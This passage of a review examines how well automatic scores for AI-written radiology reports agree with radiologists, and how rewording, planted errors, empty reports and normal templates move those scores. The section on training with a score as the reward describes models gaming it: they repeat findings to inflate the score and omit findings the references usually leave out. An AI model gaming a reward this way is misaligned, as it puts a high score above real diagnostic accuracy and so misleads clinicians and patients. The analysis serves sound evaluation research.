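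The choice of language model and its reasoning effort can also change agreement considerably. FineRadScore's tau-b on the RadEvalExpert findings was 0.17 with GPT-4.1 mini but 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 4.6, GREEN's agreement with the experts on RaTE-Eval fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high effort. Bologna and colleagues also trained an open model on RaTE-Eval's scores. That model reached 0.58 on new reports from that set, better than any of their prompts, but only 0.19 on RadEvalExpert.

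### CT reports and the question of significance

Earlier sets with counted errors covered only chest X-rays, so Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT, the set of 300 altered CT reports on which they tested RadMatch. They started with 100 reports from several US centers, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. An LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each report three times in the same style and inserted between zero and seven errors. Apart from the errors, the three versions were supposed to have the same content and similar length.

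Four radiologists took part, and two of them independently compared each candidate with its reference report. They did not know which errors the LLM had inserted. They logged the type of each error and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. They also ranked the three versions of each report, once by faithfulness to the reference and once by how well the impression answered the referring doctor's question.

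The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings. For the 16 candidates without inserted errors, they rarely logged any, with three in 32 readings. They averaged 1.3 errors per reading for candidates with one or two inserted errors and 4.2 for those with five to seven. Of the 1,582 errors, 57% were false findings, 14% were statements with the wrong degree of certainty, and 9% were omissions.

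The radiologists rated only 29% of all errors as significant, partly because they considered 71% of the false findings insignificant. The findings an LLM invents are often benign, such as a small cyst that no doctor would act on.

The table gives tau-b between the two radiologists who read each report, and between the scores and the radiologists:

| Judgment | Between radiologists | RadMatch | CRIMSON | RadFact | GREEN |
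|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Significant errors | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Ranking by faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Ranking by answer to the doctor's question | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ were close to useless here. None of them got above 0.11 for either kind of error count.

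The radiologists' lower agreement on significant errors may be partly statistical. They logged an average of only 0.77 significant errors per reading, so most counts were zero or one, and a single disagreement could change a report's rank. On RadPref, agreement on significant errors was higher, at 0.77, perhaps because those candidates differed more obviously from the reference. The radiologists who read the CT reports still agreed fairly well about which version was best, so they could often agree on a ranking without agreeing on which errors mattered.

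The automatic scores were furthest behind the radiologists in ranking reports by how well they answered the doctor's question. Agreement with the radiologists was below 0.40 for both RadMatch and CRIMSON, compared with 0.67 among the radiologists themselves. Neither score was built to judge the impression separately, and a report with few errors can still answer the doctor's question incorrectly.

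Corbière and colleagues also had three radiologists audit RadMatch's individual decisions. Each reviewed 20 pairs of reports, most of them CT, with candidate reports from 13 AI models and six fixed "normal" templates. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions and confirm or correct them. They accepted 98.5% of its decisions about which findings matched, and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it had counted were errors of some kind.

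RadMatch was again weakest at judging which errors were significant. It had labeled 100 errors significant, and the radiologists agreed on 75. They downgraded 21 to insignificant and decided that the other four were not errors. They also upgraded ten errors that RadMatch had labeled insignificant and added three significant errors that it had missed. By their count there were 88 significant errors, and RadMatch had labeled 85% of them as significant.

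Those figures are probably too favorable, because the auditors, like RADPEER reviewers, saw the answer they were checking. Only one radiologist checked each pair, and the radiologists agreed so little about significance on MetricEval-BodyCT that a second auditor might have kept a different 75.

### Longer reports have more errors

A report that makes more statements can contain more errors. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RadRef* a tau-b of 0.546 between report length alone and the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal. Corbière and colleagues got 0.59 by counting the words in each candidate report, higher than both RadGraph F1 and RadFact.

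Length does so well because of how researchers usually calculate tau-b. They pool all 200 candidates and compare every possible pair, for a total of 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900. Each of the 50 studies has four candidates, which make six pairs, so only 50 × 6 = 300 pairs compare two reports on the same X-ray. The other 98.5% compare reports on different patients. One report might be a single line about a healthy chest and the other a paragraph about someone in intensive care with fluid, tubes and a partly collapsed lung. A score that only tracks how complicated the patient is can put most such pairs in the right order, even if it can't distinguish a good report from a bad one.

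Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray:

| Score | Tau-b, same X-ray only |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.480 |
| GREEN | 0.399 |
| RadFact | 0.358 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.284 |
| BERTScore | 0.134 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.093 |

BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that uses runs of up to four words, picked the better of two reports on the same X-ray 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the studies, BLEU-4 picked the better report 71% of the time.

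These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 and 0.65 that GREEN and CRIMSON get on all of ReXVal, because Schwartz and colleagues counted only false findings and omissions. But pooling accounts for some of the difference, since on the same two kinds of error, every score that uses a reference report ordered 7 to 26 percentage points more pairs correctly with pooling than without.

The comparison is also difficult because all four candidates for a study resemble the reference, so the differences between them are small and noise in the radiologists' counts matters more. It especially disadvantages the scores that Yu and colleagues used to select candidates. For example, the report with the highest RadGraph F1 in a huge collection is likely to be one that RadGraph F1 overrates.

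Schwartz and colleagues stand to benefit from this result because they propose a rival score that works without a reference report and does worse when the studies are pooled. Other teams' data partly support them. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compare only candidates for the same study. But when Xu and colleagues did something similar, GREEN barely changed, going from 0.18 to 0.20, so pooling doesn't inflate every score on every dataset.

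For ranking AI models, the comparison on the same X-ray is more relevant. All the models on a leaderboard read the same images, so the difficulty of the cases cancels out, and the ranking depends on whether the score is higher for the better of two reports on one patient. Pooled agreement would matter more to a hospital that wanted to know which of the day's drafts needed the most careful check, though simply picking the longest drafts could also help with that.

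### What a perfect score would get

RadMatch agrees with radiologists on significant errors in CT reports at least as well as radiologists agree with each other, though a score can meet that standard and still be far from accurate.

Suppose each candidate has a true number of errors, T. Radiologist i counts Xᵢ = T + Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is noise that is independent of T and of the other radiologists' noise, and equally large for everyone. All that two radiologists' counts have in common is T, so the correlation between them is

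r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A perfect score would equal T. Its correlation with one radiologist would be √r. Averaging k radiologists divides the variance of the noise by k, so its correlation with their mean would be

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If two radiologists' ratings correlate at 0.5, a perfect automatic score would correlate at √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with one radiologist's ratings and at √(3/3.5) ≈ 0.93 with the average of six radiologists' ratings.

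Suppose a score correlates at 0.5 with each radiologist, as the radiologists do with one another. Its correlation with the truth is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71, so it is as accurate as a single radiologist. Its correlation with the mean of six radiologists would be 0.71 × 0.93, or about 0.65. Someone who compared that 0.65 with the 0.5 between radiologists might wrongly conclude that the program was more accurate than a radiologist.

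This makes the figure of 0.81 for agreement between radiologists on ReXVal hard to use. Ostmeier and colleagues report it, but elsewhere in the same paper they give a range of 0.48 to 0.64 for agreement between the experts. The 0.81 may compare each radiologist with the group instead of with another radiologist. If so, it is a reasonable benchmark for automatic scores that are also compared with the group, and RadMatch, at 0.79, agrees with the group almost as well as a radiologist does. The comparison still doesn't show how accurate RadMatch or the radiologists are.

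The formulas hold for Pearson correlation. Tau-b has no equally simple rule, but if the values are normally distributed, Pearson correlations of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.93 correspond to taus of about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.75. On the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.40 and RadMatch got 0.45. By the same conversion, a perfect automatic score would get about 0.56 with a single radiologist. This is only a rough guide, because error counts are small whole numbers with many ties.

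The assumption most likely to fail is that radiologists' mistakes are independent. Suppose that half of the variance their counts share comes from a mistake they all make, unrelated to the true number of errors. Two radiologists still correlate at 0.5, but the results for the scores change:

| Score | With one radiologist | With the mean of six |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Score that repeats the shared mistake | 0.71 | 0.93 |

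The perfect score now looks worse than the one that reflects the radiologists' shared mistake. Adding more radiologists doesn't fix this, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

The results in MetricEval-BodyCT hint that the radiologists shared some mistakes. The number of errors the LLM inserted matched each radiologist's total about as well (0.70) as the radiologists' totals matched each other (0.69). If the radiologists' mistakes were independent, the first figure should have been clearly higher, so they were probably overlooking or dismissing many of the same inserted errors. Some of those errors may have been too trivial to mention, in which case the radiologists were right and the LLM's count was wrong.

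The reference report is a more serious source of shared mistakes. In ReXVal, RadEvalExpert, RadPref and MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists judged each candidate against a reference report. If the reference misses a tumor, as in Tracey's case, the radiologists will all repeat its mistake. They will agree with one another, a good LLM judge will agree with them, and tau-b will go up.

### Who runs the tests

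Most of these figures come from teams testing their own scores. GREEN, CRIMSON, RadMatch and VERT each ranked first, or close to first, in the paper that introduced it. Bologna and colleagues, who also introduce a score, complain that researchers mostly propose and validate such scores in isolation.

Teams that design scores also write some of the tests. Baharoon and colleagues, who designed CRIMSON, put together RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which a score has to rank candidate reports as three chest radiologists did. CRIMSON got all 30 right, and GREEN came second with ten. But three cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the X-ray, which CRIMSON takes into account and the other scores in the test don't. Another three test whether a score avoids giving credit for normal findings, which is one of CRIMSON's design principles. RadJudge is decent evidence that CRIMSON does what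 its designers intended, but weaker evidence that it is three times as good as GREEN.

When Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON on RadPref, they got the same agreement that its creators had reported. Nothing suggests that the published numbers are wrong, but a score agrees less with radiologists on reports that its creators didn't use. On RadEvalExpert, Corbière and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.23 for CRIMSON, and Bologna and colleagues got between 0.20 and 0.26 when they ran it with three other LLMs on the findings sections. Both teams were promoting competing scores, but they got similar results independently.

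GREEN did best of the scores tried on RadEvalExpert, but that test may not be as independent as it looks, because Justin Xu and Jean-Benoit Delbrouck worked on both the score and the test.

Reusing a small set adds to the problem. If a team tries several prompts on ReXVal's 200 candidates and keeps the one with the highest tau-b, the choice will partly reflect luck, and Ostmeier and colleagues warn that new scores may overfit to ReXVal. Comparing a score with a much simpler method helps check for this, but few teams publish such a comparison. Corbière and colleagues published one in which a single prompt agreed with the radiologists more closely than their own method, RadMatch, on the total number of errors in CT reports (0.66 versus 0.53).

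## What happens when reports are rewritten or models are trained on the score

A score can agree with radiologists for the wrong reason. On ReXVal, for example, a report's length agrees with their judgments when used as a score. To find out what affects a score, researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They reword the reference report, plant errors in the candidate, or submit a candidate that has nothing to do with the image. Many scores change considerably when only the wording changes. A model trained to raise its score can therefore do so by copying the reference radiologist's habits, whether or not it gets better at reading X-rays.

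### Rewriting the reference report

Jeong and colleagues wanted to know how much a model's grade depends on the reporting practice of whoever wrote the reference. With guidance from a board-certified radiologist, they listed eight ways in which reports differ without much change in clinical meaning:

| Practice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Headings and bullet points | Continuous prose |
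| Choice of section | Comparison with earlier scans in the findings | The same comparison in the impression |
| Scope | Every finding, normal or abnormal | Only the main abnormalities |
| Anatomical detail | Heart and mediastinum described separately | "Cardiomediastinal silhouette" |
| Measurement | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" | "Mild cardiomegaly" |
| Terminology | "Cardiomegaly" | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
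| Hedging | "Worrisome for" | "Concerning for" |
| Negation | "No pleural effusion" | "Pleura appear normal" |

From this list they derived 12 kinds of rewrite, since some practices can vary in two directions, such as adding detail or removing it.

Their program, REREF, uses OpenAI's o3 model to rewrite the whole reference report in the requested way. The model then checks that the rewrite made the requested change and didn't change the diagnosis or implied treatment. If the rewrite fails the check, o3 tries again, up to five times by default. REREF skips impossible requests. For example, o3 can't add a measurement to a report that mentions a "mildly enlarged heart" without inventing one.

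Thirteen radiologists then checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each kind of rewrite in each of the four collections. Two radiologists rated each pair independently. A third joined if they disagreed, and a fourth decided if all three gave different ratings. The radiologists rated 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found minor discrepancies in 9.4%. Six pairs, or 1.2%, had a major discrepancy that could lead a doctor to a different decision. In a separate test, the rewritten report was judged at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs.

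The low rate of major discrepancies depends partly on the instructions, which told the radiologists to treat reports as equivalent even if one left out a normal finding or said "moderate" instead of giving a measurement. That is sensible for most chest X-rays, but a doctor tracking the size of a finding might object.

To check the rewrites, the radiologists compared whole reports, but Jeong and colleagues scored only the findings sections. Moving a diagnosis from the findings to the impression keeps the whole report equivalent but removes content from the scored section. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this can exaggerate the effect of such rewrites.

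### How far the scores moved

The main experiment used 13,533 X-ray studies. Jeong and colleagues scored the same reports from the nine models against the original references and then against the rewritten ones.

Each kind of rewrite produced 36 changes in average score, one for each of nine models on each of four collections. Jeong and colleagues divided these changes by the score's normal variation, the standard deviation of the 36 original averages, and then took the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the changes. The table shows the average range over the 12 kinds of rewrite and the range for the worst one.

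| Score | Average range | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

If a rewrite lowered all 36 averages by the same amount, the range would be 0 and no ranking would change. A wide range means the rewrite affects some models or collections much more than others. CRIMSON is the most stable, probably because it ignores normal findings.

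One rewrite merged separate statements about the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) into statements about the "cardiomediastinal silhouette". On the ReXGradient-160K collection, this raised MedVersa's RadCliQ score (with the sign reversed so that higher is better) by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma-4B's by 0.13, although neither model had read the X-rays any differently. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on that collection, and MedGemma-4B uses it in 0.7%.

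Rewriting the reference reports can change which model ranks first. On MIMIC-CXR, RadCliQ ranked Libra first and CheXOne third when Jeong and colleagues used the original references. When they condensed the normal findings in those references, CheXOne came first and Libra second. Across all 12 kinds of rewrite, CheXOne was significantly ahead in six, Libra in two, and the other four were statistical ties between them. These results probably understate the effect, because Jeong and colleagues kept the score from the original reference wherever a rewrite was impossible.

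Rewriting the reports left most comparisons between models unchanged. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the four collections give 144 comparisons. The typical rewrite both reversed the order of the two models and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0% of comparisons for RadCliQ, 7.6% for RadGraph F1 and 4.7% for RaTEScore. Such changes were rare for CRIMSON and CheXbert F1. A large gap between two models is therefore fairly reliable, but a narrow lead at the top of a leaderboard may not be. Combining several rewrites, as when one radiologist is brief in every respect, changed the rankings more.

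It is unclear which ranking of Libra and CheXOne a hospital should believe. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing a model should use references that follow the hospital's own conventions, since following those conventions may be part of what makes a report good there.

### One candidate scored 0.833 and 0

In an IU X-ray example from Jeong and colleagues, the reference report mentions a stable granuloma, a small and usually harmless scar, in the left lung. CheXagent's report missed the granuloma but correctly described the pleura, the lining of the lungs, as otherwise normal. GREEN scored the report 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a condensed version that the radiologists had validated.

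Five matched findings and one significant error would produce the score of 0.833:

5 / (5 + 1) = 0.833

The condensed reference replaced the detailed normal statements about the pleura with a more general one. GREEN no longer treated CheXagent's statements as a match. With nothing matched, the numerator is 0, and so is the score:

0 / (0 + 1) = 0

A score of 0.833 is too high for a report that missed the abnormality, a stable granuloma, since all the credit came from normal findings. But 0 is too low, because a report that got everything wrong would also score 0, and this finding seldom needs treatment.

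CRIMSON should give the same score both times, because it doesn't count normal findings. But that score depends heavily on how its LLM judges the granuloma. It would be 0 if the LLM gave the granuloma a weight of 0.25, and 1 if the LLM classified it as benign and gave it a weight of 0.

### Planting errors in the candidate

Rewriting a candidate report can test whether a score responds to errors and whether it tolerates rewording. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) ran both tests on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in different countries. The original reports varied a great deal. Those from Taiwan were full of abbreviations, and machine translation had left one German report describing a gastric tube as "subphrenically blanked out".

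GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then inserted a few errors into the rewrite to make a candidate. Banerjee and colleagues scored each candidate against both the original report and the error-free rewrite. The errors should be the same in both comparisons, so a score that measured only content would barely change.

Six of the seven scores changed significantly at every hospital. Average BLEU-2 rose from 0.13–0.25 against the original reports to 0.69–0.74 against the rewritten ones. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.36–0.52 to 0.65–0.71. The exception was a version of FineRadScore in which GPT-4 counts the lines that need correcting. The count was 3.6–4.9 lines per report against the originals and 3.3–4.6 against the rewrites.

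The experiment exaggerates the effect of style on word-matching scores. Banerjee and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave the other lines unchanged when it inserted the errors, so each candidate was nearly a copy of the rewritten reference. Real AI drafts rarely match a reference so closely. FineRadScore may also have had an advantage, because GPT-4 was judging its own paraphrases.

A doctor of internal medicine and a radiology resident counted the errors. FineRadScore's rank correlation with their counts was between 0.34 and 0.60 using the original references, and rose at five of the six hospitals using the rewritten ones. Each of the other scores had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals, even with the rewritten references. One Australian candidate report had six errors but a BLEU-2 of 0.42, because swapping "left" for "right" changes very few words. Another had one error but a BLEU-2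 of 0.09, because it was much longer than its one-sentence reference.

For *ReEvalMed*, researchers made smaller changes. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 alter one aspect of a report at a time, such as location, size or wording, and clinicians reviewed the results. Half of the 400 pairs contain a clinically significant error, and the other half contain a harmless difference. A good score should be low for the significant errors and high for the harmless differences. These are the averages out of 100:

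| Score | Significant errors | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |

Only CheXbert F1 and GREEN rated the harmless differences higher than the significant errors, and only slightly. But the comparison puts scores that measure overlap at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered words. They did this so that no score could do well just because two reports looked alike. BLEU's 37-point gap therefore comes partly from the length of the passages.

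The results for single aspects are easier to interpret. When rewritten reports put a finding in the wrong place, CheXbert F1 still averaged 99.9, as expected, because its checklist doesn't record location.

The same study tested whether scores fall steadily as errors get worse, using five versions of each of four reports. All the scores were higher for the version with one serious error than for the version with harmless factual slips. The harmless version changed more of the text, so the scores apparently reflected the amount of editing. Four reports are too few to say how often this happens.

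### CT reports and the limits of planted errors

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on chest CT reports from seven models. When an LLM rephrased the reports, RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on which model had written them. GREEN changed least, along with CRG, a CT score based on lists of abnormalities.

They then inserted errors into reference reports and compared each altered report with the original. One error lowered GREEN by 0.08 and several errors lowered it by 0.61. BERTScore fell by about 0.02 even with several errors.

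For the last test, Sharma and colleagues took the 25 reports from each model on which eight scores disagreed most, 175 in all, and had clinical experts rate them. The rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph F1, and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the word-matching scores, including BERTScore. CRG's correlation was negative, although CRG had been one of the two most stable scores when reports were rephrased. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence of a score's quality, since a program that gave every report the same score would be perfectly stable.

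Choosing cases where the scores disagreed probably made CRG look worse than it would on ordinary reports, because a score that often differs from the others produces more of these cases. The 0.70 that Sharma and colleagues report for GREEN is also much higher than its tau-b of 0.16 on the altered CT reports that Corbière and colleagues used. The kind of rank correlation Sharma and colleagues used usually comes out higher than tau-b, but not by that much. Sharma's reports came from seven models and may have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank than edited copies of good reports.

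Sharma and colleagues had no one independently validate the LLM's edits, which mostly swapped sides or turned "present" into "absent". Bologna and colleagues were more careful in their VERT study. They had GPT-4.1 insert one, two or three significant errors, either false findings or omissions, into reference reports on several types of scan. A separate prompt then checked whether each change was anatomically and clinically plausible, and GPT-4.1 redid those that weren't. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. Bologna and colleagues concluded from their error analyses that LLM judges tend to miscount errors such as omissions, even when their overall scores correlate with expert ratings.

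It is easier to check whether a planted error is plausible than whether it is significant. Radiologists judged most of the errors they found in MetricEval-BodyCT insignificant, so an LLM judge that ignores a planted error may be right.

### An empty report against MAIRA-2

A report with no information about the patient should score worse than a useful draft. Schwartz and colleagues tested this on 150 MIMIC-CXR studies by comparing reports from Microsoft's MAIRA-2 with an empty report. The table shows how often the empty report got the better score, with ties counting as half.

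| Score | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert similarity | 13.3% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

An empty report matches nothing, so GREEN should give it 0, its lowest score, and the empty report can at best tie. If all of GREEN's 10.7% comes from ties, MAIRA-2 must have scored 0 on about 21% of the studies. BERTScore's 90.7% probably reflects how the program handles blank text more than it reflects MAIRA-2's performance.

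CRIMSON scores an empty report above MAIRA-2's more than half the time because it treats an empty report like a normal one. MAIRA-2 can at best tie when the patient is healthy, and it scores lower when the patient is sick if its false findings outweigh its correct ones. CRIMSON's preference for empty reports was not apparent when Schwartz and colleagues compared ReXVal reports on the same X-ray, where it had the best agreement with radiologists.

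Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef to compare a report with an image model's estimate of what the X-ray shows. In a larger set of 500 studies, it scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports lower than an empty report. That share changed by 15 percentage points when the team switched to another image model, so the image model's mistakes probably caused many of the low scores, though some of the reports may have been poor.

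### A template that calls every patient normal

The fixed template that beat most CT models contains more text but no more information. Corbière and colleagues built a template for each collection from its normal training reports. For CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, they used the most common normal report word for word.

Chest X-ray models did better than CT models against such a template. On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten models made significantly fewer serious errors than the template. The best, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08 per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. On IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy, no model was significantly better than the template.

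Some CT models seem to describe a typical patient instead of the one in the scan. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE studies where the reference mentions it, and in 49% of those where it doesn't. NV-Reason-CT, one of only two models to beat the template on CT-RATE, reported it in 47% and 11%, respectively.

The older scores gave the template opposite rankings on CT-RATE. BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN all ranked it above every model. CheXbert F1 ranked it last, because the template never mentions a disease and so can't match any.

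The template could also have done well because the radiologists' reference reports left out real abnormalities that the models reported. In one CT-RATE case, NV-Reason-CT reported a catheter running into the stomach of a patient on a breathing tube. The reference didn't mention a catheter, but such a patient could easily have had one.

Corbière and colleagues calculated how many of these mistakes would change the result. On the CTRG-Chest collection, NV-Reason-CT averaged 2.67 significant errors per report, compared with 2.39 for the template. Of the model's 2.67 errors, 0.65 were unsupported claims. The model would tie with the template if 0.28 of those 0.65 claims, or 43%, did not count as errors. On AMOS-MM, a collection of abdominal scans, a tie would require 69% in the most favorable case. On a third collection, Merlin-CT, the best model was already level with the template.

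If the references are at fault, however, the threshold is only about half as high, as Corbière and colleagues mention in an appendix. When a reference omits a real finding, the template misses it too, so correcting the reference would remove one error from the model's count and add one to the template's. Only about 22% of the model's unsupported claims on CTRG-Chest, and 35% on AMOS-MM, would then have to be true.

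Those shares are high for claims that would change a patient's treatment, but not impossible. Radiologists would have to re-read the scans to determine how many of the claims were true. The calculation also covers only the models that came closest to the template, and most models were much further behind it.

Changing the weights doesn't help models beat the template in many comparisons either. With equal weights for omissions and false findings, models significantly beat the template in two of the 41 comparisons. They do so in seven when a false finding counts half as much as an omission, and in 13 when it counts a quarter as much.

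### When the score becomes the reward

Developers can train a model on the same scores they use to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Preference fine-tuning similarly trains the model to favor whichever draft in a pair was marked as better. The CheXalign project used GREEN instead of human graders to evaluate the drafts. According to Corbière and colleagues, the trained models wrote reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly by repeating themselves.

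Under GREEN's formula, repeating findings can raise a report's score. A draft with four matched findings and one omission scores 0.80. If the draft states everything twice and GREEN counts the matches twice, the score rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, because the omission still counts only once.

Corbière and colleagues tested this on ReXVal by padding the 200 candidates in three ways:

| Padding | Change in GREEN (higher is better) | Change in RadMatch's error count (lower is better) |
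|---|---|---|
| The whole report repeated | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Five generic normal statements | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | +2.33 |

Repetition raises GREEN scores but has almost no effect on RadMatch, which matches a repeated finding to the same finding in the reference. GREEN's rank correlation with the radiologists (tau-b) was 0.63 on the repeated reports and 0.62 on the originals. Repeating every report raises the scores without much affecting their order, so the usual test, rank correlation with radiologists, can't detect this weakness.

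Repetition is at least easy to spot. It is harder to notice when a model learns the habits of the radiologists who wrote the references. Suppose that a model suspects an abnormality. Ignoring the radiologist's false findings, the probability that the reference mentions it is

p = P(present) × P(noticed if present) × P(written down if noticed)

Only P(present) is about the patient. If the model gives an abnormality a 90% probability of being present, and radiologists notice 80% of such abnormalities and write down 60% of those they notice, then the probability that the radiologist's report mentions it is p = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43. Under a reward that counts a false finding and an omission as one error each, mentioning the abnormality adds 0.57 errors on average and leaving it out adds 0.43, so the model scores better by leaving it out, despite the 90% probability that it is present.

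P(written down if noticed) reflects reporting practice, so a model trained on the reward learns house style along with accuracy. P(noticed if present) is worse to learn from, because the model learns to repeat the radiologists' misses. A model would lose little reward if it learned to ignore faint shadows behind the heart, like the one the radiologist missed on Tracey's first X-ray.

The effect could be large. In the VisualCheXbert study, the report label was negative for 101 of 151 enlarged hearts. A model that correctly reported all 151 would be marked down for 101 false findings, so it would get a worse reward than a model that never mentioned an enlarged heart, which would have at most 50 omissions. A model would do best by learning which patients' enlarged hearts radiologists don't mention. The labels came from impressions, so the imbalance is probably smaller in findings sections.

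The reward also determines how cautious the model is. With equal penalties, the model should mention a finding only if p is above 0.5, far above the roughly 13% at which Chan and colleagues' average radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. A model trained this way would omit many cases of possible pneumonia that a radiologist would report.

A model can also earn reward through its wording, probably with less effort. MedVersa gained on MedGemma-4B when the references used "cardiomediastinal", and a model trained on RadCliQ could make the same gain by adopting the word. A hospital might like a model that has learned its house style, because the drafts would need less editing. But the higher score is misleading if developers present it as evidence that the model has become better at reading X-rays, and the learned style is less useful if a hospital with a different style buys the model.

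This matters for current models because developers still use reinforcement learning to train them to write reports. Jeong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues that does this and reports results with the inverted version of RadCliQ. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, RadCliQ's rankings typically changed more than those of the other clinical scores when the style of the reference reports changed.

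Existing countermeasures solve parts of the problem. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, which removes much of the reward for copying a radiologist's template. But it penalizes omissions and false findings equally, so it still rewards a model for leaving out a finding that the reference probably omits. RadMatch counts errors, which removes the benefit of repetition. Corbière and colleagues showed this by adding three kinds of padding to fixed reports, which is a much easier test to pass than training a model on the score. Training produces a vast number of drafts, and some may exploit weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

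Rewriting the references at random during training could reduce the reward for copying one radiologist's wording, but REREF can't add findings that the original radiologist missed or left out. REREF could be more useful as a check after training. If a model's improvement shrinks when developers score it against rewritten references, some of the improvement probably came from matching the style of the original reports.

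## Blind studies in which radiologists grade human and AI reports alike

In a blind study, radiologists look at the image and grade a report without knowing whether a person or an AI model wrote it. They grade the archived report alongside the AI reports, so they can find mistakes in it. A draft that described the tumor on Tracey's May film could have earned credit in such a study if the graders also saw the tumor.

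Few teams run these studies. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* found that only four of 14 report-writing models had been graded by humans, typically two to four radiologists. AI reports on chest X-rays usually get somewhat lower grades than archived human reports. But the graders rarely object to the same sentences, so the result depends heavily on how many graders must share an objection for it to count.

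### Flamingo-CXR

One of the first large blind studies tested Flamingo-CXR, a chest X-ray model that Google researchers adapted from a general model for images and text. The final version of the study is *Collaboration between clinicians and vision-language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2024). A 2023 preprint, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, describes an earlier round in which 16 radiologists in India graded 554 cases, 304 from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from an Indian hospital group. Two radiologists graded each report.

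The graders had two tasks. In the preference test, they saw an X-ray with the radiologist's and the AI's reports in random order and chose the more useful one, or called them equivalent. In the error-correction task, they saw one report at a time, marked any passage they disagreed with, wrote a replacement and said whether the error was clinically significant. An earlier team at Google gave graders the archived report as a reference when counting errors in the reports of another model, Med-PaLM M. The Flamingo-CXR graders had no reference report, so they could correct the radiologist's report as freely as the AI's.

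The preprint gives these averages per report:

| Cases | AI, all errors | AI, significant | Archived, all errors | Archived, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| India, normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| US, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The AI reports had fewer errors than the archived ones on the Indian X-rays, but three times as many on the abnormal US X-rays. Tanno and colleagues note that the US reports are more detailed and follow templates less closely, which makes them harder for a model to learn from.

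The Nature Medicine version used a larger group of graders, 27 radiologists from the US and India, according to Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*. In the Indian cases, they found clinically significant errors in both reports 24.8% of the time, in only the AI report 22.8% of the time, and in only the archived report 14.0% of the time. In total, 47.6% of the AI reports and 38.8% of the archived ones had a significant error. These rates are far higher than the preprint's, and the AI reports no longer do better than the archived ones. The larger panel probably explains much of the increase, because the more people check a report, the more likely one of them is to object to something.

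In 60% of the Indian cases with a significant error, only one of the two reports contained one. Tanno and colleagues interpreted a similar result in the preprint as a sign that the AI and the radiologists might complement each other. That may be right, but graders who check the same report also tend to flag different errors, so some of the mismatch must come from the graders. The AI and the radiologists also had trouble with some of the same X-rays. Both reports had a significant error in 24.8% of cases, compared with the 18% (0.476 × 0.388) expected if their errors were unrelated.

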